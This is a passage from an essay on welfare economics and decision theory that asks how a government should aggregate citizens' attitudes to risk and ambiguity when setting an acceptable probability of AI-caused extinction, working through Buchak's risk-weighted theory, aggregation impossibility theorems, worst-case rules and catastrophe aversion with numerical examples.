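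For Jones's three citizens and an AI that brings 10% growth, the limits fall to 19.4%, 2.5% and 0.9%. But this probably counts some of their caution twice. Jones fitted his utilities to what people pay to reduce small risks of death, and a person with r(q) = q² pays twice as much for such a reduction as an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities. If people behave as if a year of life were worth six years' consumption, and they use this risk function, the year is really worth three to them. The last column of the table refits the utilities accordingly. (The last two columns are illustrations based on Jones's formula, and treat the rest of a person's life as a single outcome.)

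| γ | Expected utility | r(q) = q², Jones's utilities | r(q) = q², refitted utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 19.4% | 28.3% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

So evidence that people break the independence axiom doesn't by itself justify halving Jones's limits.

A pollster who asks people for their limits avoids this problem, since their answers already include their caution. But the government still needs to know r to combine those answers. If Ana reports a limit of 20% and follows expected utility, her present life is 80% of the way from catastrophe to success. If she reports 20% and uses r(q) = q², then r(0.8) = 0.64, so her present life is only 64% of the way and she would gain much more from success.

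### When society can still add people up

A policy can be written as a grid, with a row for each person, a column for each state of the world, and in each cell how well that person fares in that state. Under the ex ante Pareto rule, society judges each row as that person does. Under statewise dominance, society can also judge each column separately. In 1968 the economist W. M. Gorman proved a theorem about overlapping groups like these rows and columns. It implies that if how well people fare can vary freely and at least two people influence society's judgment, the value of the grid must be a sum of values, one for each cell.

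Each person's own ranking must then be a sum over states, so what happens in one state can't change how much another state matters. Expected utility has this form, but a ranking with a curved risk function does not, because the weight of a state depends on whether it is one of the better or worse ones. Society can therefore add up people's utilities if everyone with influence follows expected utility and shares the same probabilities. If someone with a curved risk function has influence, nobody else can, and society must copy that person's ranking. Society could also ignore everyone with a curved risk function and add up the other people's utilities, which the weak Pareto rule allows but the strong rule forbids.

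Allais's lottery shows the conflict for a society that treats people alike. The example follows an argument in Nebel (2020), *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer A to B and D to C. One policy gives Ana A and Ben D, and another gives Ana B and Ben C. A single draw decides both payments. If any of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, the policies differ only in which person gets which payment. On the other tickets, the outcomes are the same. A society that treats Ana and Ben alike and respects dominance must therefore be indifferent between the policies, even though both people prefer the first.

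Several theorems generalize this point. Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin (2004), in *Social Aggregation Without the Expected Utility Hypothesis*, asked when society can satisfy the Pareto principle both before and after uncertainty resolves. They proved three impossibility results for people with different probabilities. When everyone shares the same probabilities, they found exact conditions that people's rankings must meet, and theories other than expected utility can also meet them. Zuber (2015) considered a wide class of rankings that satisfy dominance but may violate the sure-thing principle, and found that Harsanyi's aggregation works only if everyone, including society, follows expected utility with the same beliefs.

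*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives a generalized utilitarian sum from dominance conditions without assuming expected utility for individuals or for society. This supports Harsanyi's formula with weaker assumptions than his, but the result cannot accommodate people who choose as Allais described. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* reports that aggregation also fails in one model that replaces the risk function with caution about unknown probabilities, even when everyone considers the same set of probabilities possible.

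These results all require that policies can affect people differently. In the original AI gamble, everyone ranks catastrophe lowest and success highest, so an option that is better in every state is better for everyone, and the conflict can't arise. A government can then add up people's risk-weighted values. If Ana and Ben both use r(q) = q² and have equal weights, their joint limit is 6.5% instead of 12.5%. If people have the same utilities but different risk functions, adding their values is the same as averaging the functions. For utilities of 0, 80 and 100, a person with r(q) = q has a limit of 20%, a person with r(q) = q² has a limit of 10.6%, and their joint limit is 14.0%. Mongin and Pivato likewise report that theories of this kind aggregate well when everyone has the same utility function.

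The conflict returns with the disappointing AI, which Ana liked slightly more than her present life and Ben liked less than his. The unweighted sum is 175 for no deployment and 170 for the disappointing AI. Suppose society is offered a 10% chance of no deployment and a 90% chance of the disappointing AI. With r(q) = q² for both people, Ana values this at 81.62 and Ben at 88.07, a total of 169.69. Society would therefore prefer the disappointing AI for certain to a 10% chance of replacing it with no deployment, even though it ranks no deployment higher.

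McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, keep a different part of Harsanyi's theory. In the fixed-population version of their theorem about people who might never exist, society again takes the view of an observer with an equal chance of being each person, but this observer need not follow expected utility. The theorem then no longer guarantees the full Pareto rule, which would in effect require independence again. For Ana and Ben, with r(q) = q², the limit becomes 8.5%. It is higher than 6.5% because the cautious observer also dislikes the risk of having Ana's present life instead of Ben's, which makes refusing the AI less attractive.

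### A cautious observer behind the veil

Buchak uses the same device to argue for a theory of justice. The people in her argument choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where, like Harsanyi's observer, they have an equal chance of being anyone. She assumes that they agree on how good each life is but, unlike Harsanyi, has them use the risk function. Because reasonable people differ in how cautious they are, she needs a reason to pick one function for all of them.

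Buchak's reason comes from how we treat strangers. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you can't tell whether it is a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks you should choose ice, even if you would choose heat for yourself, because you can't impose a risk on someone without knowing that he would take it. Under her Risk Principle, you should follow the person's attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

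If everyone behind the veil has that default attitude, they will give extra weight to the possibility of being badly off. Society should therefore give extra weight to people who are badly off compared with others, but not all the weight, which is what Rawls wanted. With r(q) = q², a society in which everyone has a utility of 4 is better than one with the start-up's spread of utilities, although the second has a slightly higher average. Buchak also argues that people who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification than people who end up well off.

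She cites an experiment by Eric Nord in which people judging health policies counted the interests of the worst off about five times as much as those of the best off. Most of them were less cautious than that about their own health. This fits her view that society must use the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, while individuals may be bolder. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that her starting assumption of an equal chance of being anyone is untenable.

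Buchak considers only policies with certain outcomes, and Nebel asks how her view would extend to risky ones. His weights match r(q) = q², so the worse of two equally likely possibilities gets three quarters of the weight. Cat and Dan face four policies whose outcomes depend on a coin toss.

| Policy | Heads (Cat, Dan) | Tails (Cat, Dan) | Value to Cat | Value to Dan | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
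| 1 | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38 | 26 | 30 |
| 2 | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39 | 29 | 32 |
| 3 | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| 4 | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

Suppose a government scores the distribution after heads and the distribution after tails, then gives the worse score more weight. It will choose policy 1 over policy 2, by 32 to 31.5, although Cat and Dan both prefer policy 2. If it instead calculates each person's risk-weighted value and then gives the worse-off person more weight, it will choose policy 3 over policy 2, again by 32 to 31.5, although policy 2 has the better distribution whichever way the coin lands.

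An observer behind the veil would treat being Cat or Dan after heads or tails as four equally likely possibilities. This observer prefers policy 4 to policies 1 and 3. Yet Cat and Dan both prefer policy 3 to policy 4, and by Buchak's own standard, policy 1 has a better distribution than policy 4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Choosing behind the veil therefore violates both the Pareto rule and dominance. Nebel shows that this can happen with any theory that combines the veil with a rejection of the sure-thing principle.

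He claims only to weaken Buchak's argument from the veil, not to refute risk-weighted theory, and he succeeds. The veil was supposed to yield policies that a government can justify to each person, but here it yields one that is worse for both people.

The objection has less force for a decision about extinction alone. With r(q) = q² and catastrophe assigned zero utility for everyone, the observer's limit always lies between the lowest and highest personal limits. For Ana and Ben it is 8.5%, between their personal limits of 2.5% and 10.6%. The Risk Principle itself is harder to apply, because a government can't follow each citizen's attitude when all of them must live with the same decision. Buchak says that if a sizable minority would refuse a risk, the fact that most people would take it isn't reason enough to choose it for an acquaintance. Applied to AI, this view would put the limit near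 that of the most cautious reasonable citizen, though her paper doesn't take that step.

### Should a government correct such preferences?

The statistician Leonard Savage, who made the sure-thing principle an axiom of his own theory, chose A and D when he first saw Allais's question. Then he arranged the options by ticket number, as in the table above, and concluded that his first answer had been a mistake. A government might reasonably think that many citizens would do the same, and prefer to act on the answers they would give after reflection.

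A person's risk function may also reflect a factual error. The economist John Quiggin proposed a theory that is mathematically the same as Buchak's when probabilities are known, but he interpreted the function as optimism or pessimism. On his interpretation, a person who gives a 99% chance of survival a weight of 98% has misjudged the chance. A planner who knows the true probability has no more reason to copy that mistake than to copy any other false belief.

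The best argument for correction is that the risk accepted by people who do not follow expected utility can depend on when they decide. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI won't work, in which case life will go on as now. If it does work, deploying it carries an 8% risk of catastrophe. Ana, with r(q) = q², has to vote on a ban before anyone knows whether it works. Allowing deployment is worth 80 × 0.96² + 20 × 0.46² = 78.0 to her, and a ban is worth 80, so she votes for the ban. If the AI then works, deploying it is worth 100 × 0.92² = 84.6, so she regrets her vote and wants the ban lifted. If it doesn't work, the ban makes no difference to her. The highest risk of catastrophe she would accept is 5.6% before she learns whether the AI works and 10.6% after she learns that it does, while under expected utility it would be 20% at both times.

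Buchak's defence is that utilities and probabilities don't settle how much the worst possibilities should matter to a person, and that averaging is only one way of combining them. Ana could say that she judges the plan as a whole, and that a 4% chance of extinction is too great a risk to take for a 46% chance of success. She has made no mistake about the odds or about what she wants. Cibinel argues that it is very hard to justify overriding unanimous preferences when people have the same evidence as the planner, know what is good for them, and have coherent and reasonable attitudes to risk. He allows that overriding them may be legitimate when people have worse evidence or irrational preferences. Buchak too would call some caution unreasonable, such as never driving anywhere for fear of an accident.

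A government could find out which case it faces by explaining the odds and the problem of timing to a sample of citizens and asking for their limits again. If their answers don't change, it should respect them. Doing so causes little difficulty for the AI gamble, because a sum of risk-weighted values works when everyone faces the same outcomes. But a government that defers to such preferences on taxes or hospitals, which help some people at others' expense, must sometimes violate dominance.

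A government that decides to correct people's caution also has to correct the value of life, because what people pay for safety reflects the same caution. Refitting the utilities this way and applying ordinary expected utility gives Jones's three citizens limits of 48.6%, 8.7% and 3.5%, up to about twice what they would accept themselves.

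## When the probability itself is unknown

We have assumed that everyone knows the probability of catastrophe and agrees on it. For AI, nobody knows this probability, because there is no record of earlier superintelligent systems from which to estimate how often they kill everyone. Growiec and Prettner describe the probabilities of both extinction and abundance as "highly uncertain".

Economists speak of risk when a situation comes with probabilities, as roulette does, and of uncertainty when it doesn't, as in a horse race. Mongin and Pivato explain that anyone who satisfies the axioms of Savage's theory still acts as if they had given each horse a probability, though different people may give the same horse different probabilities. But a person may be unwilling to settle on any single number, which is called ambiguity. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) uses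 a definition in which a person facing ambiguity has a set of possible probabilities in mind and assumes that one of them is right without knowing which.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn has a winning colour.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (0 to 60) | Chance of winning |
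|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | nothing | nothing | 1/3 |
| Black | nothing | $100 | nothing | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | nothing | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | nothing | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Each time they choose the bet whose odds they know. But the first preference makes sense only if they expect fewer than 30 black balls, and the second only if they expect more than 30.

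A yellow ball pays the same under both bets in each pair, so these choices violate the sure-thing principle, as Allais's did. A risk function doesn't explain them, because it still requires a single probability of drawing black. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion, and Dean and Ortoleva's *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging* counts it among the best-known regularities in how people choose.

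### Judging a gamble by its worst probability

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits these choices. A person calculates a bet's expected utility under every probability they consider possible, and judges the bet by the lowest result. The lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3 for black or yellow and 1/3 for red or yellow.

In the AI gamble, the worst-case rule leaves the personal limit at (a − s)/(a − d) but compares it with the highest probability in the range. Jones's citizen with γ = 2 has a limit of 4.9% for an AI that brings 10% growth. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is somewhere between 1% and 8%. Life without the AI is worth 325 to this citizen. Deploying it is worth 326.3 at the midpoint of 4.5%, so someone who uses the midpoint accepts the gamble. At 8%, deploying it is worth 314.3, so someone who follows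 the worst-case rule refuses.

A less pessimistic person could take a weighted average of the two ends of the range. With these numbers, the citizen refuses if the worse end gets more than about 56% of the weight.

Pessimism can also favour deploying the AI, because the future without it is uncertain too. Suppose Ana's 80 for no deployment assumes no other disaster happens, and the chance of a disaster that kills everyone is between 0 and 15% unless a successful AI prevents it. Refusing is then worth 68 to her in the worst case, so she would accept a risk from the AI of up to 32%. Applying the worst-case rule only to the AI biases the comparison towards refusing.

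### When the sum overrules everyone

Suppose a government could build a hospital in either Ana's town or Ben's, depending on a survey of the ground. All anyone knows is that each town's chance is between 0.3 and 0.7. The hospital is worth 1 to the person whose town gets it and nothing to the other. The government could instead build a small clinic in each town, which would give Ana and Ben 0.4 each.

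Ana and Ben each judge the hospital by their own worst case, which is 0.3, so both prefer the clinics. But the hospital's total value is 1 wherever the government builds it, and the clinics' total is 0.8. A society that adds up utilities and then applies the worst-case rule to the total builds the hospital, against the wishes of both. Its caution makes no difference, because the hospital's total doesn't depend on the survey.

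Ana and Ben couldn't both prefer the clinics if they followed expected utility with a shared probability. Each would prefer the clinics only if their own town's chance were below 0.4, but the two chances add up to 1. Under the worst-case rule, each acts as if their own town's chance were 0.3, so they don't share a probability.

Society could instead add up the two worst-case values. The hospital then scores 0.6, so the government builds the clinics and everyone is content. But this society would prefer the hospital to the clinics if it were certain to be in Ana's town, and also if it were certain to be in Ben's, yet it rejects a hospital that will be in one town or the other. It therefore violates statewise dominance, like the societies that deferred to people with curved risk functions.

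Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud proved a general version of this conflict in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*. For people who follow the worst-case rule, their theorem needs these conditions:

- Everyone's ranking, including society's, is complete, transitive and continuous.
- When the odds are known, everyone, including society, follows expected utility. Mixing two uncertain options with the same option of known odds doesn't change their order, and a weak form of the sure-thing principle holds.
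- For each person, there are two options with known odds that this person ranks differently while everybody else is indifferent.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.

Society's ranking must then be a weighted sum of its members' rankings, and two people can both have positive weight only if neither cares whether odds are known or unknown. Anyone averse to ambiguity therefore either has no influence or decides alone, even if everyone has the same range of probabilities in mind.

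The hospital example shows why. With known odds, the value of a bet on an event plus the value of the opposite bet equals the value of winning plus the value of losing. With unknown odds, Ana values the two bets at 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the two outcomes at 1 + 0 = 1, a shortfall of 0.4 per unit of difference between winning and losing. Society must judge options that matter only to Ana as she does, so its shortfall must also be 0.4 per unit. If the two outcomes are instead a hospital in Ana's town and one in Ben's, society is indifferent between them, so the difference is zero and the shortfall should be zero. But if society's ranking is a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's, their shortfalls add up to 0.8. The contradiction disappears only if the shortfall per unit is zero, which means neither Ana nor Ben minds ambiguity.

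The problem also arises with a milder form of caution. The "smooth" model represents a person's dislike of ambiguity as a curved function of utility instead of a focus on the worst case. The paper constructs an example in which two people with this attitude both reject an option to which society is indifferent.

### Extinction as a shared worst case

Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud's theorem relies on options that matter to only one person. In the AI gamble everyone loses in the same state, so if everyone has the same range of probabilities for catastrophe, everyone also has the same worst case. If the range is 1% to 8%, the worst case is 8%, and deploying is then worth 92 each to Ana and Ben, a total of 184. If society adds up their utilities first and then takes the worst case, it gets 200 × 0.92, which is also 184. Refusing is worth 175 either way, so society deploys.

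In general, society should deploy when q, the top of the range, is no higher than the social limit P*. P* is still the weighted average of personal limits from the earlier sections, so a social limit already worked out for a known probability doesn't need to change. Because this average lies between the lowest and highest personal limits, society never overrules a unanimous decision.

The conflict returns when the AI's gains go to different people in different outcomes. Suppose two people live in rival countries and their lives are each worth 80 today. A successful AI would give 100 to the person whose country controls it and 70 to the other, and each country's chance of control is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. At the worst probability in that range, a successful AI is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70 = 79 to each person, so both refuse it even if it can't cause a catastrophe. Their total utility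 after success is always 170, compared with 160 today, so a society that adds up utilities accepts a risk of extinction of up to 5.9% for an AI that neither person wants.

People can insure against this danger, unlike extinction. If the two countries agree in advance to share the gains, and transfers hurt the giver as much as they help the receiver, each person gets 85 whoever controls the AI. People in both countries would then accept a risk of up to 5.9%, the same as society. Some of the conflict will remain if much of what they fear is losing power or national security, which are harder to share than money.

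Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud mention another rule that respects unanimity, which is to judge each option by the utility of whoever does worst under it. This rule is less cautious than it sounds. For Ana and Ben, with death at 0 and success at 100, it gives a limit of 20%, because refusing leaves Ana at 80 and Ben at 95. That is Ana's own limit, and she accepts more risk than Ben because her present life is worse.

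### People who disagree about the odds

Harsanyi's theorem also fails if people follow expected utility but disagree about the probabilities. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the Pareto rule then leads to dictatorship, according to Nakamura's *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025). Suppose the AI gives the winning country's citizen 100 and the loser's 40, and each is 90% sure that their own country will win. Each expects 94, more than the present 80, so both want the AI. But the total is 140 whoever wins, compared with 160 today. They agree only because each thinks the other is wrong, which economists call spurious unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argued in 2004 that society need not respect such agreements. They kept the Pareto rule only where people share probabilities, and found that society must use a weighted sum of people's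 utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities.

A government that averages people's estimates of AI risk can end up rejecting a deployment that everyone supports, depending on the weights it uses. Suppose Ana, whose limit is 20%, thinks the risk is 19%, and Ben, whose limit is 5%, thinks it is 4%. Both want to deploy. With equal weights, the average estimate is 11.5%, below the social limit of 12.5%, so society deploys too. If Ana is an expert and her estimate gets three quarters of the weight, the average is about 15.3% and society refuses. Society is sure to respect unanimity only if each person's weight in the average estimate equals their share of influence over the social limit. I would still side with the government that listens to the expert, because if Ana is right about the risk, Ben's support for deployment is a mistake by his own standards.

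In Alon and Gayer's *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), society's range of probabilities comes from people's disagreement. Each person maximizes expected utility using their own probability, and society follows the worst-case rule. Under two conditions similar to the Pareto rule, society's utility is a weighted average of people's utilities, and its range contains only weighted averages of their probabilities. If Ana's estimate is 2% and Ben's is 15%, society's range must lie between 2% and 15%. If society rules out nobody's estimate, its worst case is 15% and it refuses the AI, although the average of the two estimates is only 8.5%.

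### Respecting fewer agreements

When individuals have ranges too, a common response is to limit which unanimous preferences society must respect. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) counts only preferences that hold under every probability a person considers possible. Ana prefers the clinics if her town's chance of the hospital is 0.3, but not if it is 0.7, so her preference doesn't count. Ben's doesn't either, so society may build the hospital. Like the argument about spurious unanimity, this is reasonable because Ana fears one result of the survey and Ben fears the other.

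Under this principle, if people's preferences are varied enough, society's utility is again a weighted sum. Society's range of probabilities may contain only those that everyone with a positive weight considers possible. If Ana's range is 1% to 8% and Ben's is 5% to 20%, society's range must stay between 5% and 8%. If Ben's range started at 10% instead, the ranges wouldn't overlap, and society would have to give either Ana or Ben no weight.

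That seems unacceptable to me. Society would have to ignore Ben's utility as well as his estimate, so his life would count for nothing because of his opinion about AI. The Nordic researchers' very different estimates of the risk suggest that such disagreement is likely in practice.

Nakamura shows that overlapping ranges may not be enough. In his model, people consider some probabilities more plausible than others, and society can give everybody weight only if there is a probability they all consider most plausible. Suppose Ana and Ben both think any risk from 1% to 10% is possible, but Ana's best guess is 4% and Ben's is 5%. Society must then ignore one of them. His theorem assumes that utility has no upper or lower bound, so it doesn't apply directly to Jones's citizens with γ above 1, whose utility has an upper bound.

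Danan and colleagues also offer a weaker principle that never forces society to ignore anyone. It applies only when people's tastes agree about the outcomes of the options being compared. Ana and Ben agree about every gamble between catastrophe and success, since each wants a higher chance of success, but they disagree about how good present life is by comparison. The principle therefore applies when society compares two ways of deploying the AI, but not when it decides whether to deploy the AI at all. Under this principle, society's range may contain any probability between the lowest and highest that people consider possible, and it may be as narrow as a single probability. If Ana's range is 1% to 8% and Ben's is 10% to 20%, society could settle on 1% or on 20%.

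Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, narrow that choice by requiring that if nobody is confident that one option is at least as good as another, society isn't confident of it either. If this requirement applies to every pair of options, it fails even when everyone has the same range of probabilities. In their example, a reform brings Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and the reverse in the other, and each state has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Ann isn't confident that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because she would expect to gain 10 if the state that favors her had probability 0.8. The same is true of Bob. But together they lose 40 in either state, so a society that weights them equally is certain that the status quo is better.

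If the demand covers only options on which tastes agree, society's range must include a compromise between each of Ana's probabilities and each of Ben's. With the two ranges above, it must contain at least one value from 8% to 10%, so society can no longer settle on 1%. If society also follows Danan and colleagues' weaker principle and everyone has the same range, society must use exactly that range.

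### A planner who doubts every estimate

The true probability may also lie outside everybody's range. Economists call this misspecification. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend the worst-case rule to cover it, and Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, gives the extended rule to a planner who acts for society. The paper introduces the problem with AI regulation, citing Jones among those who fear extinction, and asks what a policymaker should do when experts disagree so much. (The 2026 revision has a new title, *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*.)

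The planner considers every probability, including those outside the range, but adds a penalty to the expected utility for those further away. The value of an option is the lowest sum of

expected utility under p + λ × (distance of p from the range)

over all probabilities p. The distance here is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A high λ means that the planner trusts the range, and as λ grows without limit, we get the ordinary worst-case rule.

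With equal weights, the average of Ana's and Ben's utilities is 0 for catastrophe, 87.5 for no deployment and 100 for success. This planner deploys only if the top of the probability range is at most 12.5% under the ordinary worst-case rule, 7.7% if λ is 100 and 4.4% if λ is 50. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.) So with a range of 1% to 8%, the planner deploys under the ordinary rule and refuses if λ is 100. If λ is 50, the planner refuses a risk of 4.7% that Ana and Ben would both accept.

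Mudekereza then asks which range such a planner would adopt if any range between people's estimates were allowed. The planner is assumed to pick the range that gives the highest welfare under the best policy. A wider range can only make the worst case worse, so the planner chooses a single probability. Mudekereza proves that this probability is always one person's estimate, never an average, and presents this as an impossibility result because one person's belief replaces everybody else's.

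The result is worse for AI. Deploying looks best when the risk looks lowest, so a planner who chose between deploying and refusing in this way would adopt the most optimistic estimate available. This is wishful thinking, which is odd for a rule meant to make planners careful. If we instead require the planner to use the whole range between people's estimates, the most pessimistic one determines the choice and those in the middle make no difference.

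Mudekereza shows how a planner can average people's beliefs, but the method requires people to have different tastes and to share some probability. In the paper's example, each person has a best estimate and a range around it, and the ranges are all the same size, just wide enough to meet at a single point. If Ana's best estimate is 2% and Ben's is 10%, and we measure distance in percentage points, the ranges meet at 6%, which society uses. However, there is no reason to expect people's ranges to be exactly that wide.

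### Who sets the range

The strongest practical objection to worst-case rules is that whoever sets the range of probabilities effectively makes the decision. Mudekereza points out that research on combining people's preferences gives planners no guidance on how to choose the range. If the social limit is 12.5% and the range is 1% to 8%, society deploys. But if someone persuades the government to include an estimate of 13%, society refuses, however many other experts think the risk is tiny.

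Suppose 49 experts put the risk at 3% and one puts it at 80%. The average is about 4.5%, and a society that uses the average deploys. A society that follows the worst-case rule and includes every expert refuses. If it excludes the one expert as an outlier, its worst case falls to 3% and it deploys. Under the worst-case rule, a company that wants to deploy would only need to get the highest estimates dismissed as unserious, and its opponents would only need to find one credible expert who is very worried.

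Expected utility also requires someone to choose a probability, so the problem isn't unique to worst-case rules. But an average of experts' estimates changes little when one expert among fifty joins or leaves, and it responds to everything we learn. Under the worst-case rule, evidence that the risk is probably 1% instead of 6% changes nothing if it doesn't rule out 13%.

A compromise is to add a penalty to the expected utility under each probability, with larger penalties for less plausible probabilities, as Nakamura does for individuals. Society then judges deployment by the lowest total. Suppose its utilities are again 0, 87.5 and 100, and the 3% estimate has no penalty while the 80% estimate has a penalty of 70. Deploying is worth 97 at 3% and 20 + 70 = 90 at 80%, both above 87.5, so society deploys. If the penalty for 80% were 60, the lower value would be 80 and society would refuse.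 Whoever sets the penalties therefore has nearly as much influence over the decision as whoever sets the range of probabilities.

None of these rules removes that power, but a government can make it harder to abuse. It can ask one group to set the range or the penalties and another to set the social limit, and keep each group's answer from the other until both have finished. Experts who don't know whether the limit is 5% or 15% can't easily choose a range to get the decision they want.

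## Whether society may be more cautious than its members

A planner who doubted everybody's estimates of the risk could refuse an AI that Ana and Ben both wanted. Society might also be more cautious than its members when everyone knows the probability. Many people feel that a 10% chance that all eight billion of us die is worse than the certain death of 800 million. Economists call this catastrophe aversion, which Rheinberger and Treich define as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same average. Both cases average 800 million deaths, but in the first either everybody dies or nobody does.

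Harsanyi's sum can include two reasons for this feeling, people's wish for humanity to continue and the interests of the unborn. To see whether there are others, suppose that the unborn don't count and that people care only about their own lives. If a lottery picks the 800 million victims, each person has a 10% chance of dying either way, so by Pareto indifference society must treat the two events alike. Jones's model also treats them alike, because it counts only each person's total risk of death, whether from cancer or AI.

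A society that prefers the certain loss to a 10% chance of extinction would also accept slightly more deaths to avoid the gamble. Suppose the lottery picks 808 million people, so that each person's risk is 10.1%. Everybody then prefers the gamble, but society still chooses the lottery. Giving up the independence axiom for society would not remove this disagreement, because any rule that depends only on each person's prospects must rank the gamble higher. Catastrophe aversion therefore conflicts with ex ante Pareto even without independence.

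### Priority to people who end up worse off

One reason for society to be cautious is the priority view in ethics, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A planner can apply this view ex post by taking the square root of each person's utility in every outcome and then averaging. Because the square root rises more slowly at higher levels, a gain at a low level counts for more than the same gain at a high level.

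If all citizens are identical, with γ = 2, and the AI brings 10% growth, then by Jones's formula a citizen's life is worth 325 without the AI and 341.7 with it. Death is worth 0, so each citizen accepts a risk of catastrophe of up to 4.9%. At a risk of 3.5%, deploying the AI is worth 329.7 to each citizen, so they all want it. The planner compares √325 = 18.03 with 0.965 × √341.7 = 17.84 and refuses. The planner's limit is 2.5%, so at any risk between 2.5% and 4.9% the planner blocks an AI that every citizen wants.

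The planner can argue that people would be as badly off as possible in a catastrophe, so preventing it matters more than making people richer. But the citizens have already weighed death against wealth, and nobody else's interests are at stake. The planner would stop even a single citizen, living alone, from taking the risk, and would forbid a patient from having an operation with a 3.5% risk of death and the same possible benefit. Most people would think the patient should decide.

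The limit also depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 100 to every utility, including that of death, leaves the citizens' choices unchanged but raises the planner's limit from 2.5% to 3.6%. A planner who used logarithms instead of square roots, with death at zero, would refuse any risk of death.

Priority can instead apply ex ante, to each person's prospects, as in the square-root society from the discussion of Harsanyi's axioms. If its citizens are identical, that society has the same maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe as they do, 4.9%, but it doesn't follow expected utility theory.

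Neither kind of priority explains the feeling about extinction. Rheinberger and Treich point out that both kinds treat a shared risk of death the same as a certain loss of lives if the expected number of deaths is equal. The ex post planner is more cautious than the citizens about both, because each death reduces the planner's total by the same amount, however many other people die.

### Aversion to shared risk

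Al-Najjar and Pomatto (2018), in *Aggregate Risk and the Pareto Principle*, describe a planner who does distinguish between the two events. Everyone still follows expected utility, including the planner. But society has to respect unanimous preferences only between options in which people's fates are independent, as they are in most car accidents. Two further axioms say that a higher chance of the best outcome for everyone is better, and that groups of equal size count equally. In a very large population, the planner must then rank outcomes by

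φ(average of people's utilities)

where φ is an increasing function and each person's utility runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. If φ is a straight line, this is Harsanyi's sum with equal weights.

When people's fates are independent, the law of large numbers makes the average almost certain, so the shape of φ doesn't affect which option the planner prefers. But when everyone shares the same fate, the average is uncertain, and a planner whose φ flattens as it rises dislikes that uncertainty.

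Suppose φ is the square root. If the AI has a 3.5% chance of killing all our identical citizens, the planner refuses to deploy it, because the limit is still 2.5%. If the AI is instead certain to kill 3.5% of them, chosen by lottery, and enrich the rest, the average utility will be 329.7. That is more than 325, so the planner deploys it. The planner's limit for deaths of this kind is 4.9%, the same as the citizens' own.

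This planner shares the feeling about extinction, but would accept many more deaths on average to avoid it. With the square root, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 19% of people, since √0.81 = 0.9. To avoid a gamble that kills 800 million people on average, the planner would let 1.5 billion die, nearly doubling everyone's risk of death. With a φ closer to a straight line, the planner would accept fewer extra deaths, but would still sometimes raise everyone's risk against their wishes.

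The planner's choices can also depend on people whom the decision doesn't affect. Suppose half of humanity lived where the AI could neither help nor harm them. The planner's limit for the other half would rise from 2.5% to 4.2%, because the average utility could no longer fall to zero. This may seem right if what matters is that some humans survive, but the limit would rise just as much if the unaffected people lived on a distant planet and no one here would ever meet them. Unaffected people don't change the planner's choices under Harsanyi's sum.

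### Whether people share this aversion

A government might claim to be cautious on the public's behalf if the public were averse to catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies that asked people to choose between policies with different distributions of deaths. Of the 19 results they list, 13 show people accepting the more catastrophic option, three show aversion to it, and three are mixed.

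In one study of 222 people, 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. In another, more than 70% of several hundred students would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person than the frequency of accidents that kill 300.

People's willingness to gamble with lives depends a lot on how the choice is worded. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatens 600 people, one with a certain result and the other a gamble with the same average result. When the question described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result, but 78% chose the gamble when it described them as deaths.

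Two of the three results that show aversion come from unusual settings. One is from a survey of 22 senior French officials responsible for local safety, and another is from questions about nuclear accidents, which people especially dread. In the third, 100 of 118 respondents would sacrifice one person in a group of 100 to save the other 99 rather than expose each member to a separate 1% risk. When other researchers repeated that study, 42 of 53 respondents preferred the separate risks.

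Rheinberger and Treich warn that the questions are hypothetical and that most involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. They also report that people may answer as they do because they can't feel the difference between one large number of deaths and another, which would make the answers a poor guide. We can therefore learn little about extinction from the studies, but they undermine the claim that the public wants a planner to dislike shared risks as such.

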